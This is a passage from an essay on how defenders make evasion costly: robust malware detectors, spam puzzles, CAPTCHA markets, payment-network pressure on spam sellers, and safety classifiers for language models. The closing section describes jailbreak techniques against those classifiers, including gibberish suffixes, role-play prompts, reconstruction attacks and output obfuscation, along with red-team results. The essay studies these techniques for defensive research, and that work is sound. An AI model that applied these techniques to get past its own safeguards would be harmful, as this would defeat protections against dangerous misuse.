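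| Internet addresses it contacts | Yes | Discard |
| Details in the file's header | Yes | Discard |

They first had to redefine some of the features. A program can load a library function when it starts or later while it runs, and switching between the two is easy, so they treated both as one feature. They also replaced the separate features for each brand of packer with a single feature for any packer. They turned counts into yes-or-no features, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files. An attacker can make malware open extra files but can't easily avoid opening the files it needs.

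These decisions rest on expert judgment. Incer and colleagues did not take malware apart to see how hard each feature was to remove, and they accepted that an attacker could probably replace an imported library with some effort. Such judgments can be wrong. For example, they presumed that malware authors could not get a trusted company's signature, but Microsoft has described attackers who obtained trusted certificates for signing their malware by impersonating registered businesses. Their list of trusted signers would probably have excluded those impostors, because it contained only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data. It would not have helped against someone who stole a listed company's signing key.

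### The price in missed malware

Incer and colleagues tested their detector on more than a million programs submitted between 2011 and 2014 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They trained it on scans from before a given date, tested it on the 40,000 scans that followed, and repeated this for five dates. At a false positive rate of about 1%, an ordinary classifier that used every feature caught 74.6% of the malware on average, while the monotone classifier caught 61.9%.

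They call this drop of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The monotone classifier also had fewer features to work with, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from monotonicity. The ordinary classifier does better only while nobody tries to evade it. Incer and colleagues cite earlier work on the same kind of detector in which an attacker who knew the model could evade it by changing five features on average.

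A defender can recover most of the lost detections by running both classifiers and flagging a program if either one does. In one combination, the monotone classifier caught 56% of the malware and the ordinary one raised the total to 73%, again with about 1% false positives. The ordinary classifier alone caught 74% on the same data. The attacker's easy changes can't hide the 56%, but the attacker can hide the other 17% by evading the ordinary classifier.

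The guarantee covers only altered copies of malware the detector already catches, so new malware can still get past it. A monotone classifier trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of the malware from the period just after. By June 2014 it caught only 44%, and its false positive rate had risen from 1.0% to 4.6%. Monotone detectors therefore need retraining too, though not to catch old malware padded with harmless code.

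Microsoft began using monotone models in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, after reading this research. It runs them alongside ordinary models, which detect more malware overall. Microsoft reported that one monotone model protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught. It gave no false positive rate for that model, so the figure shows that monotone models improve detection in practice, but not how often they flag harmless files.

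Monotonicity also helps when a detector monitors a program as it runs, because the program can't cancel an alarm by behaving innocently later. In *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection* (2018), Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, most of them at the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, applied it to logs of program behavior, so that each new line could raise a program's score but never lower it. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

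On complete logs, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.999998 and the best monotone model had 0.994. When the models scored each program after every line and the highest score counted, the monotone model still had 0.994, but the ordinary one fell to 0.511. The ordinary model had learned to rely heavily on signs of harmlessness, and a harmless program may not have shown any in its first few lines. This was a hard test for a model trained only on complete logs, but early detection matters. The monotone model flagged one piece of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, after about 350 events, when stopping the program would have saved the remaining files.

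### When additions lower the features themselves

A monotone classifier can still fail if its features are badly chosen. Some detectors measure each character's share of a program's readable text. An attacker may find it hard to remove text, but adding other text reduces the share of every character already there. The classifier's score can then fall even though the attacker has only added text.

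Gimenez and colleagues therefore require monotonicity at both stages. Let P ≤ P′ mean that the attacker can turn program P into program P′ with the changes available. Let φ(P) be the list of features that the detector extracts from P, and let f be the classifier that scores the list. Suppose that f is monotone and that

P ≤ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′)

Then no sequence of the available changes can turn a flagged program into one that passes. Gimenez and colleagues call such a detector certifiably robust because the proof covers every change on the defender's list, including untried combinations.

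They also prove the converse, that any detector robust in this sense is equivalent to a monotone classifier working on suitably transformed features. The detector's own verdict can serve as the only feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for harmless. No available change can turn a robust detector's 1 into a 0, so this feature is monotone. The theorem guarantees that suitable features exist wherever a good robust detector exists, but the verdict doesn't help someone who hasn't built that detector yet.

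The choice of features mattered more than the choice of classifier in their experiments. They compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs, with 40 features they had picked because attackers would find them hard to reduce. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had caught. With the EMBER features, a monotone neural network withstood all the attacks on 71.5% of the samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. With the 40 chosen features, both networks withstood all the attacks on every sample.

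The monotone network's guarantee made it much worse at detection. With the chosen features, its AUC was 0.690, compared with 0.899 for the ordinary network. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.762 with the monotone constraint and 0.923 without it. Gimenez and colleagues preferred a random forest, another method based on decision trees, which was not monotone. It had an AUC of 0.946 and withstood the attacks on 98.5% of the samples. But each attack ran for at most a minute and had no access to the detector's internals, so the 98.5% figure is weak evidence that the forest would withstand an adaptive attacker with more time.

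They also built ERDALT, a detector that uses examples of disguised malware to learn which combinations of features attackers can't reduce. With the EMBER features, it withstood the attacks on 96.0% of the samples and had an AUC of 0.930, both better than the ordinary network's results. Its guarantee holds only if the training examples cover every kind of change an attacker can make, so a new technique could get past it.

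### A test on 224,965 Android apps

Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce the drawbacks of monotonicity. They used 224,965 apps from Google Play, dated from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of which were malware. Their detectors represented each app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses it contains. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 and reported results for the 30 months from July 2022. Each month, they also trained the detectors on 400 newly labeled apps, most of them chosen because the detector's predictions for them were uncertain.

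Earlier detectors of this kind use a fixed list of strings, usually 10,000, and ignore the rest. Malware changes quickly, and 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. Many also start by adding up positive and negative contributions from each string, so they have the same weakness as the spam filters that Lowd and Meek tested.

The new detector, MalSets, handles both problems. A language model first converts each string into a list of numbers, so the detector can use strings it has never met before. A small neural network then turns those numbers into 200 measurements for each string. For each measurement, MalSets keeps only the largest value among all the strings in the app:

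rⱼ = the largest value of measurement j for any string in the app

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₂₀₀r₂₀₀ + b, with no w below 0

Suppose an app's largest values on two of the measurements are 0.9 and 0.4, and the attacker adds a string with values of 0.2 and 0.6. The largest values become 0.9 and 0.6. Neither has fallen, and because the weights can't be negative, the score can't have fallen either. The neural network that produces the measurements can be as complicated as the designer likes, since only the final step has to be monotone.

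Herzog and colleagues tested five attackers, who could each add up to 100 fragments of harmless apps to a piece of malware. Two picked fragments at random, one of them without knowing which features the detector used. Two others adjusted their choices according to the detector's responses. The strongest knew the whole model and picked the fragments that would lower the detector's score most. The researchers calculated the results from records of which features each fragment adds, without building and running every altered app.

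None of the five attackers got any sample past MalSets or the four other monotone detectors in the test. The strongest attacker evaded all but one of the earlier non-monotone detectors at least 95.7% of the time. The exception was RAMDA, a neural network designed to resist such attacks, which it evaded 64.4% of the time. Even the attacker who knew nothing about the features evaded the non-monotone detectors 62.3% of the time on average. The zero evasion rates for the monotone detectors follow from the mathematics, so the results on the drawbacks of monotonicity are more informative.

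The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100. The table shows F1 with no attack and against the strongest attacker. In the last two columns, the detectors could also learn from the altered malware. In the final column, the attacker also tried to keep the altered malware out of the apps chosen for labeling.

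| Detector | No attack | Attack, no learning from it | Attack, with learning | Attack that also avoids labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets without the monotone constraint | 48.1 | 2.3 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| DRMD, the best earlier non-monotone detector | 43.6 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| MonoGBT, the best earlier monotone detector | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |

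The constraint lowers MalSets' F1 score by about a fifth when nobody attacks, from 48.1 to 38.4. A version of MalSets limited to 10,000 strings loses 18%, and the three other monotone detectors lose between 23% and 65%, compared with their ordinary versions. Against attackers who only add things, MalSets scores higher in every column. But its lead over the unconstrained version shrinks to 1.7 points when that version can learn from the attacks, which supports Lowd and Meek's case for retraining. Every detector scores low, so none would be adequate alone.

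Reading every string helped because harmless apps were then less likely to have all the features of a piece of malware. A monotone detector must score such an app at least as high as the malware, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the app. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of the malware when the detector used 10,000 strings, but only 3% when it used them all.

Applying the constraint to only part of a detector can be worse than not applying it. Ruling out negative weights in only the last layer of an older neural network lowered its F1 score from 37.5 to 17.5. The strongest attacker still evaded it every time, because the earlier layers could let harmless strings cancel out the malicious ones.

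### Removing and replacing features

The guarantee covers additions only. Herzog and colleagues say that removing or obfuscating features is feasible, but they test neither. They also say that removing malicious features from a real program without breaking it is an open problem. Their results therefore show that the detector blocks one easy way to evade it, but not how hard the remaining ways are. If a malware author can rewrite the suspicious part in an afternoon without losing anything, the detector has imposed only a small burden.

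Removing an imported function is probably harder for some attackers than for others. Gimenez and colleagues point out that it requires the program's source code, which people who rent malware from its developers may not have. The developers do have it, and can sell the rewritten version to all their customers. Monotonicity also doesn't protect the training data, so someone who can tamper with the examples may still be able to mislead the detector.

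Replacing a feature is often easier than removing it. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik studied attackers who swap one feature for another that serves the same purpose, such as "cash" for "money". Earlier models charged the attacker for every difference between the original message and the altered one:

cost = a₁|x′₁ − x₁| + a₂|x′₂ − x₂| + … + aₙ|x′ₙ − xₙ|

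Here x is the message the spammer wants to send, x′ is the version that gets past the filter, and aᵢ is how much feature i matters to the spammer. This formula assigns the full penalty for dropping "money" even if "cash" replaces it. Li and Vorobeychik's version assigns a much smaller penalty when a close substitute exists. In their simulations on the Enron emails, a large collection of real company mail, the penalty for evading the filter fell significantly, and fell further as the number of substitutes grew.

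Designers often make this worse by keeping only the most informative words, which saves computation and stops the filter from learning chance patterns in its training data. Suppose "money" and "cash" both suggest spam, but the filter keeps only "money". A spammer can then write "cash" instead, which removes the evidence without changing the meaning. The swap would help much less if the filter kept both words.

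Li and Vorobeychik tested this by training four types of classifier with between 5 and 1,000 features and simulating a spammer's attack on each one. Adding features eventually stopped helping when there was no attack, but the best number of features tended to be higher when the spammer attacked. A designer who chose the number by testing on unaltered mail would therefore tend to pick too few.

Their simplest remedy is to treat each group of equivalent features as one. A single feature can record whether a message contains "money", "cash" or a misspelling of either, so swapping one for another changes nothing. They report that this made filters significantly harder to evade. Incer and colleagues likewise merged the different packers into one feature. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of two Windows functions that both create files, which a detector should count together.

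This is compatible with the decision by Incer and colleagues to discard features that an attacker could change freely, because the filters in Li and Vorobeychik's experiments lost words for a different reason: other words were more informative on unaltered mail. A feature that adds little to accuracy may still be worth keeping if removing it would give the attacker a substitute.

Grouping works only for substitutes that the defender has thought of, and these are harder to anticipate for spam than for malware. A program that encrypts files has to open them, and there are a limited number of ways to do that. A spammer can drop almost any particular word from a sales pitch. The pitch needs to give the reader some way to respond, such as a link or a phone number, but the spammer can replace those too.

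## Charging for each attempt: puzzles, accounts and payment channels

A spammer who has found wording that passes a filter still has to send the message and collect money from the people who reply. Instead of filtering content, a defender can raise the cost of those steps, which increases c, the cost of an attempt, in the formula V × u × p − c. Legitimate senders may face the charge too, so the defender needs one that burdens spammers much more.

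### Paying with computing time

Dwork and Naor's *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* (1992) proposed requiring a sender's computer to compute a "moderately hard, but not intractable" function before sending each message. If this took ten seconds, someone writing to a friend would hardly notice, but writing to a million strangers would take about 116 days on one computer.

The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back devised independently in 1997. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without computing it. The sender's computer hashes the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number. If the result doesn't begin with n zeros, the computer changes the number and tries again. Each try has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of success, so a solution takes 2ⁿ tries on average, or about a million if n is 20. The recipient needs only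 one hash to check it, as Cook (2018) explains in *What is proof-of-work?* Because the address and time are part of the puzzle, a spammer can't reuse one solution for other recipients or save it for later.

Computer scientists call such a solution a proof of work. It requires almost no effort from the recipient, needs no bank or payment system, and works the same way whatever the message contains.

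### What the puzzle would have to cost

Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They began with a spammer who buys computers. Let m be what the spammer earns per message and K what each machine has to earn per day to be worth running. A puzzle that takes t seconds limits the machine to 86,400 / t messages a day, so spamming stops paying when

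t > 86,400 × m / K

One estimate put the cost of a machine, its electricity and its connection at about $1 a day. Spammers were then charging advertisers around 0.005 cents a message, so a puzzle would have to take about 4.3 seconds to cost a spammer as much as the message earned.

But the price of spam could rise. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents a message, and Laurie and Clayton thought that many advertisers could afford to pay that again. They estimated that a million spams led to about 30 sales, so each sale would cost the advertiser $33 at that price, less than the $50 a mortgage lead was worth. With m at 0.1 cents and $1 a day added to K for the spammer's own wages, the puzzle has to take 43 seconds, which limits each machine to 2,000 messages a day.

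Spammers would buy fast machines, so a puzzle that limited them to 2,000 emails a day would set a lower limit for people with slower computers. A puzzle that took ten seconds on a good desktop computer of the time could take an hour on a handheld one. Researchers had designed puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less, but the slowest machines still took four times as long as the fastest. With those puzzles, the slowest machines could send only about 500 emails a day, about eight times the 60 legitimate emails that the average computer sent, not counting mailing lists.

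Most spammers didn't need to buy computers anyway, because they could hijack other people's. K is then close to zero, so by the formula, no practical puzzle would make spamming unprofitable. Puzzles can still limit how many messages each machine sends. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million machines and that the goal was to cut spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail. That goal limits each machine to 250 messages a day, which requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve.

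To see who besides spammers the puzzles would affect, the researchers looked at the outgoing mail of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider on one weekday. Few customers sent enough mail in a day for the puzzles to be a problem, but many sent it in bursts. Bursts are harder for these customers because many people switch on their computers just before they write, while a hijacked machine can solve puzzles all night.

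| Assumption about spammers | Puzzle | Senders hindered, by daily volume | Senders hindered, by hourly volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| They buy their own machines | 43 seconds | 0.62% | 5% |
| They hijack a million machines | 346 seconds | 1.56% | 13% |

The result depends heavily on the number of hijacked machines, which was a rough estimate. With ten million machines, the limit would have to be 25 messages a day, fewer than the average legitimate computer sent. The estimates also favored the scheme by exempting mailing lists, which send the same message to thousands of subscribers.

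Back objected that a system could charge only for introductions, the first message between two strangers. Laurie (2004) replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* that this might well change the calculation but would add many complications. He and Clayton had wanted to know whether proof of work was enough by itself.

### Charging strangers more

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, accepted that giving every sender equally hard puzzles fails and proposed basing the difficulty on the sender's reputation. In the simpler of their two versions, a new sender has to solve a 350-second puzzle for each of the first 14 emails and a 10-second puzzle for each email after that. If a spam filter flags one of the sender's emails, the next 14 each require a 350-second puzzle again.

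One simulation assumed a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate mail. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email, and legitimate senders spent 52.

A legitimate sender must do the longer computation if the filter flagged at least one of their last 14 emails. With a 1% false-positive rate, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99¹⁴, or about 13%. The average time is therefore about 10 + 0.13 × 340, or 55 seconds, close to the simulated 52 seconds. False positives account for most of this time. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate mail, the average would rise to about 184 seconds.

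Missed spam matters much less than false positives. Even if the filter caught only half of it, a spammer would have a 1 in 16,384 chance of getting 14 emails in a row past it and earning the low price. A defender using this scheme should therefore set the filter to avoid false positives, even if more spam gets through.

The scheme does make spammers compute nearly seven times as long per email as everyone else. But at 52 seconds per email, a legitimate sender can send only about 69 an hour, and Laurie and Clayton had found that even a limit of 83 would hinder 5% of senders. Newcomers would need 82 minutes of computing time to send their first 14 emails. Liu and Camp's more elaborate version requires at least 50 seconds of computing per email, so the 13 seconds reported for ordinary users can't be right.

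The assumed filter would also block so much spam that the puzzle would add little. Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average person received 80 spams and 45 legitimate emails a day. Blocking 99% of the spam without a puzzle would leave less than one a day, or about 2% of the legitimate volume. The puzzle would make the filter's mistakes less harmful, since a sender flagged by mistake could be made to wait instead of losing the message. A later proposal extends this idea by setting the puzzle according to the filter's verdict on each message, and it keeps no record of senders. Its designers argued that spam could then cost 1,000 times as much to send as legitimate mail.

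Adoption was another obstacle. Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), repeated the case for reputation-based prices but conceded that the models assumed everyone would adopt the system at once, which rarely happens. A recipient who requires puzzles before most senders can solve them will lose legitimate mail. Clayton, in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, recalls that Bill Gates had claimed in 2004 that spam would be dealt with within months, once Microsoft's version of the idea caught on.

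### What spam earns

Laurie and Clayton had to take their sales figures from newspaper reports. In 2008, researchers got a direct measurement by infiltrating Storm, a large spamming botnet. They changed the links in some of the messages Storm was already sending to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites, and counted the visitors.

Over 26 days, Storm's machines tried to send 347.6 million of these messages advertising an online pharmacy. Only 28 recipients tried to buy something, or about one for every 12 million messages, which is roughly 1/370 of the rate Laurie and Clayton had used. The purchases would have brought in $2,732, or 0.0008 cents per message.

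Sending that much spam through a commercial service would have cost more than $25,000, about nine times what it earned. The researchers therefore suspected that Storm's operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. They estimated that the whole botnet might have earned about $7,000 a day from the campaign, but warned against applying their figures to others.

If a spammer earns 0.0008 cents a message and a machine costs $1 a day, the formula gives a puzzle of 0.7 seconds. A spammer who bought computers and earned as little as Storm would therefore have lost money on even a one-second puzzle. Storm's operators didn't buy their computers, so puzzles would have hurt them much less, despite their thin margins.

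Criminals also sold hijacked machines to each other. Around 2011, a thousand machines in Asia cost $5 to $10, and a thousand in Western countries cost about $200. With the 346-second puzzle, a machine that earned as much per message as Storm's would bring in about 0.2 cents a day. At that rate, an Asian machine would pay for itself within about five days, and a Western one in a little over three months. The puzzle would have made Western machines unprofitable if their owners cleaned them up before then. Asian machines would have sent less spam but still made a profit.

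The Storm measurements also support part of Liu and Camp's argument. About 81% of the machines that reported on their deliveries were on a widely used blacklist of spam senders, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any orders. Half of the machines listed later were added within 90 minutes. A spamming machine could therefore lose its good reputation quickly. But a mail provider with that list could refuse the machine's mail without setting it a puzzle.

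### Accounts and CAPTCHAs

Many online services require users to do some work when they open an account, instead of each time they send a message. The user has to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters. An ordinary user solves one, while a spammer who needs 10,000 accounts has to solve 10,000.

Spammers soon began paying others to solve CAPTCHAs for them. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), studied the services that sold solutions, which used software for some tests and human workers for others. The Scholarly Kitchen's *CAPTCHA* (2010) quotes their conclusion that the obstacle "should more properly be regarded as an economic one". Websites could not easily shut out the workers by changing the test. One service gave correct answers in Dutch, Korean, Vietnamese, Greek and Arabic, and solved two CAPTCHAs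 in Klingon, an invented language from *Star Trek*. Researchers later monitored two solving services for 90 days and recorded about 425,000 CAPTCHAs from 1,417 websites.

An attacker need not pay more to get past a CAPTCHA than it costs to hire a person to solve it, and that labor is cheap because almost anyone can do it. *The Cost of Beating Automated Turing Tests*, from the security company Cloudmark, gives a price of $1.39 per thousand solved CAPTCHAs. It also lists ready-made accounts at the Russian email provider Mail.ru for $5 per thousand.

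An account's price adds less to the cost of each message the longer the account lasts. If each message earned 0.0008 cents, as in the Storm campaign, a half-cent account would pay for itself after about 640 messages. A spammer would lose money if the provider closed accounts after 100 messages, but the account would add almost nothing to the cost of each message if the provider took 10,000 messages to notice. Mail from a real account may reach more inboxes than mail from a botnet, so the break-even point could be lower. Even so, closing accounts faster may raise the cost per message more than making the CAPTCHA harder.

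In an experiment with Twitter, researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers, or around 4 cents each. They learned to recognize patterns left by the sellers' registration software, and Twitter used the results to suspend accounts in bulk. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts arrived already suspended. Two weeks later, the figure was 50%.

The sellers did not change their prices, so tracking list prices alone would have missed the effect. But a buyer who gets one working account in ten pays about 42 cents for it, ten times as much as before. If half the accounts work, the price of each working account falls to about 8 cents. The drop within two weeks suggests that the sellers had begun to adapt, and that the higher price would last only if Twitter kept updating its detection.

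### Getting paid

Most pharmacy and software spam advertised shops run by affiliate programs. The spammer brought in customers for a commission, typically 40% of a drug sale, and the program supplied the goods and took the payment. To take card payments, the program needed an account at a bank willing to process them. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) note in *Priceless* that more than 95% of the revenue at one large online pharmacy came through card networks such as Visa and MasterCard.

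Some of the same researchers had earlier bought goods from spam-advertised sites to see where the money went. Three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95% of the spam in the study.

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. For example, one company had registered nearly 40% of the advertised web addresses. But a seller who loses a web address can replace it within minutes for a few dollars. A new bank account can take weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accept such customers. Banks also commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller who loses an account may also lose that money, which can be hundreds of thousands of dollars.

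The charge falls mainly on the right people because banks already set fees by reputation. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2% of each sale in processing fees, while a high-risk seller might pay 10% or more. Liu and Camp wanted to build a similar system for email from scratch.

In 2011, Visa tightened its rules for high-risk sellers, and owners of drug and software brands began reporting counterfeiters to the card networks. An investigator would buy something from a suspect site for a few tens of dollars, identify the bank that took the payment and complain to the network, which could fine the bank. McCoy and colleagues tracked what happened to the sellers after each of their accounts stopped being used, and compared accounts with and without complaints.

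| After the account went out of use | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Seller moved to a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints forced many drug sellers to change banks but did not make them more likely to stop taking payments. Some sellers could lose more than $1 million in withheld revenue when they moved. Software sellers were more than twice as likely to stop taking payments after a complaint, though this comparison is based on only 16 accounts.

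Sellers' own messages suggest that the effect on software was real. In November 2011, one program told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon reported that all such programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of a single software maker, which had pursued every program and then every new account, so a bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble almost at once.

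### How the sellers adapted

An investigator had to complete a purchase before filing a complaint, so sellers tried to turn investigators away. Some drug programs phoned new customers to check their orders. Others demanded a photo ID, a card statement or a prescription. These checks also put off real customers. After one program began asking for ID, a spammer who worked with it complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Some programs accepted orders only from existing customers, although repeat orders made up just around 30% of sales in earlier data.

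The sellers faced the same conflict that Graham had hoped to create for spammers, because the measures that protected them from detection also reduced their sales. They also had false positives, and lost revenue whenever they mistook a genuine customer for an investigator.

Other responses were less damaging to them. Two programs that sold software kept their bank accounts by dropping the products of the company that had complained, since only a brand's owner could file a complaint about it. Drug sellers began listing generic names instead of brand names, at the risk of confusing customers. Many also disguised their transactions as sales of groceries or cosmetics. About 90% of the researchers' drug purchases carried the correct category code in 2010, but nearly 70% carried a false one in the last two months of the study. False codes let sellers keep taking cards, but banks quickly closed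 these accounts once they noticed.

Several programs tried other payment methods, including PayPal, Western Union and Bitcoin. In 2012 these were poor substitutes because most customers expected to pay by card.

The screening later became more refined. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes payment processors that combined ordinary anti-fraud software with shared blacklists to block test purchases while letting real orders through. The better such a filter separates investigators from customers, the fewer sales the seller loses, so sellers were finding ways to weaken the tradeoff they had faced in 2012 between blocking investigators and keeping customers.

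Cutting off payments can also seriously harm innocent targets. The digital rights group EFF describes Soulseek, a small online community popular with underground musicians, which had been running for 17 years when PayPal stopped processing its donations without any real explanation. Someone whose email doesn't arrive can send it again, but a small website may have no other income if it loses its payment service.

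Criminals who don't sell anything can avoid the banks. Besides pharmacy advertisements, Storm sent fake electronic postcards that tricked people into running a program that infected their computers. Between four and six people per million messages ran the program, roughly 50 to 70 times the rate at which people tried to buy drugs. Each infection gave the operators another machine without a card payment. Pressure on banks also does little against the identity thieves who, in Brunton's account, replaced many of the spam salesmen.

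### When writing becomes cheap

Language models have reduced the labor of writing convincing messages and varying them. Laurie and Clayton anticipated that better writing could weaken a puzzle. They noted that legitimate promotions sent to people who had signed up for them drew responses from 0.7% to 1.6% of recipients, and that spammers might learn from how those promotions were presented. In their formula, the time needed to solve the puzzle has to rise in proportion to what a message earns. If better writing made spam sell ten times as well, the 0.7-second puzzle for Storm's pharmacy advertisements would have to take 7 seconds, and legitimate senders would have to solve it too.

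Reputation-based charges are less sensitive to this. In Liu and Camp's scheme, a spammer would still have to spend an average of about 270 seconds even if the filter caught only 10% of their messages. The greater danger is that the defender responds to more convincing spam by making the filter stricter. This would produce more false positives, which are what make the scheme burdensome for everyone else.

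A charge on payments rises automatically with the attacker's revenue. If a bank holds back 10% of a seller's revenue, the amount withheld grows tenfold when sales do. A seller who earns more also has more to lose if the account closes. Better writing may bring in more customers, but it doesn't help the seller replace the bank.

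## Filtering a language model's requests and replies together

People who jailbreak a language model need an answer they can use, and filters can make that harder to get. If a filter checks requests before the model answers them, the attacker has to disguise the request enough to get past the filter while keeping it clear enough for the model to interpret. If a filter also checks replies, the attacker has to get the model to disguise its reply too, in a form the attacker can decode.

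Spam is meant for people, but here the filter and the intended reader are both programs, and often closely related ones. The attacker has to disguise a message so that the model can decode it but the filter can't. This is possible partly because a filter that runs on every message has to use little compute, so it is usually a smaller model than the one it protects.

### An early filter for gibberish

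Some jailbreaks of 2023 added a string of characters to the request. Automated searches had found these strings, which looked like nonsense to a person but made the model more likely to comply. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas, and separately Neel Jain and colleagues, proposed detecting them by their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words of a prompt, each based on the words before it, then

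perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A prompt has a perplexity of 50 if each word had a 1 in 50 chance of coming next, and 5,000 if each had a 1 in 5,000 chance. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

The nonsense strings had far higher perplexity than ordinary text. Jain and colleagues found that the automated search was much less successful when it also had to keep perplexity low, so the filter did impose a tradeoff on that kind of attack. But in their tests the filter also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts, and attackers didn't need nonsense strings. A jailbreak written as a story or a role-play has about the same perplexity as other prose, and automated searches were soon producing readable jailbreaks too.

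### Separate filters for requests and replies

A filter that looks for harmful meaning is harder to avoid, because the attacker can't remove that meaning without losing the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) described filters of this kind for the company's Claude models. They started with a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. It might, for example, allow explanations of household chemicals but not help with acquiring restricted ones. A language model then wrote examples of allowed and forbidden requests and replies. The researchers added translated, reworded and jailbroken versions, and trained the classifiers on all of these examples. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

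The system had one classifier for requests and another for replies. The reply classifier updated its estimate of harm after every token (a word or part of a word) and stopped the reply if the estimate passed a threshold. Harmless text that came later could not undo the block, as with a monotone malware detector.

The reply classifier doesn't take the request as input, so a reply in a private code might get past it. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up such a code. An attacker then has to hide both the question and the instructions for disguising the answer.

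About 183 active outside participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, a practice known as red-teaming. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a successful report could earn up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One seemed to, but it relied on a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

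Many of the more successful red-teamers lost some of the information they wanted. They reworded questions until they looked harmless, or got very long replies that collected points from the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues thought many of these answers were much less helpful than their scores suggested. Even a model with no safety training or filters gave harmful answers to only about 16% of a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, probably because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters. On the same prompts, ordinary safety training lowered the figure to about 14%, adding the request classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

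Universal jailbreaks are the focus because making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert who can't check the model's answers needs them to be reliable at nearly every step. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information were worthless, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. That calculation treats the steps as independent, but a universal jailbreak that works on one step will probably work on the others.

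The prototype had strong results, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy. A redesigned version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. With this version, the model resisted more than 95% of a set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. However, the red-teamers had not attacked the redesigned version. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty program, which pays people for finding weaknesses, had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

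### Judging the reply in light of the request

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two types of attack that exploited the separation between the classifiers, which they describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put back together. Output obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its reply, for instance by replacing sensitive words with innocent ones. Such a reply may look harmless when read without the request.

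A single exchange classifier replaced the two classifiers and judges the reply in light of the request. It checks the request first, then keeps checking the conversation as the model writes. A request split into pieces is often easier to recognize once the model starts to assemble them. A code also hides less when the classifier has the instructions for it. The attacker now needs a disguise that the model can interpret and the classifier can't, even though both have the same text.

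To compare the designs, the researchers set both to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Red-teamers then tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, a little under half the rate.

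Those numbers are small. Even if the two designs were equally easy to break and each discovery were independent, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check replies than the older design did, so seeing the request may not account for all of the improvement.

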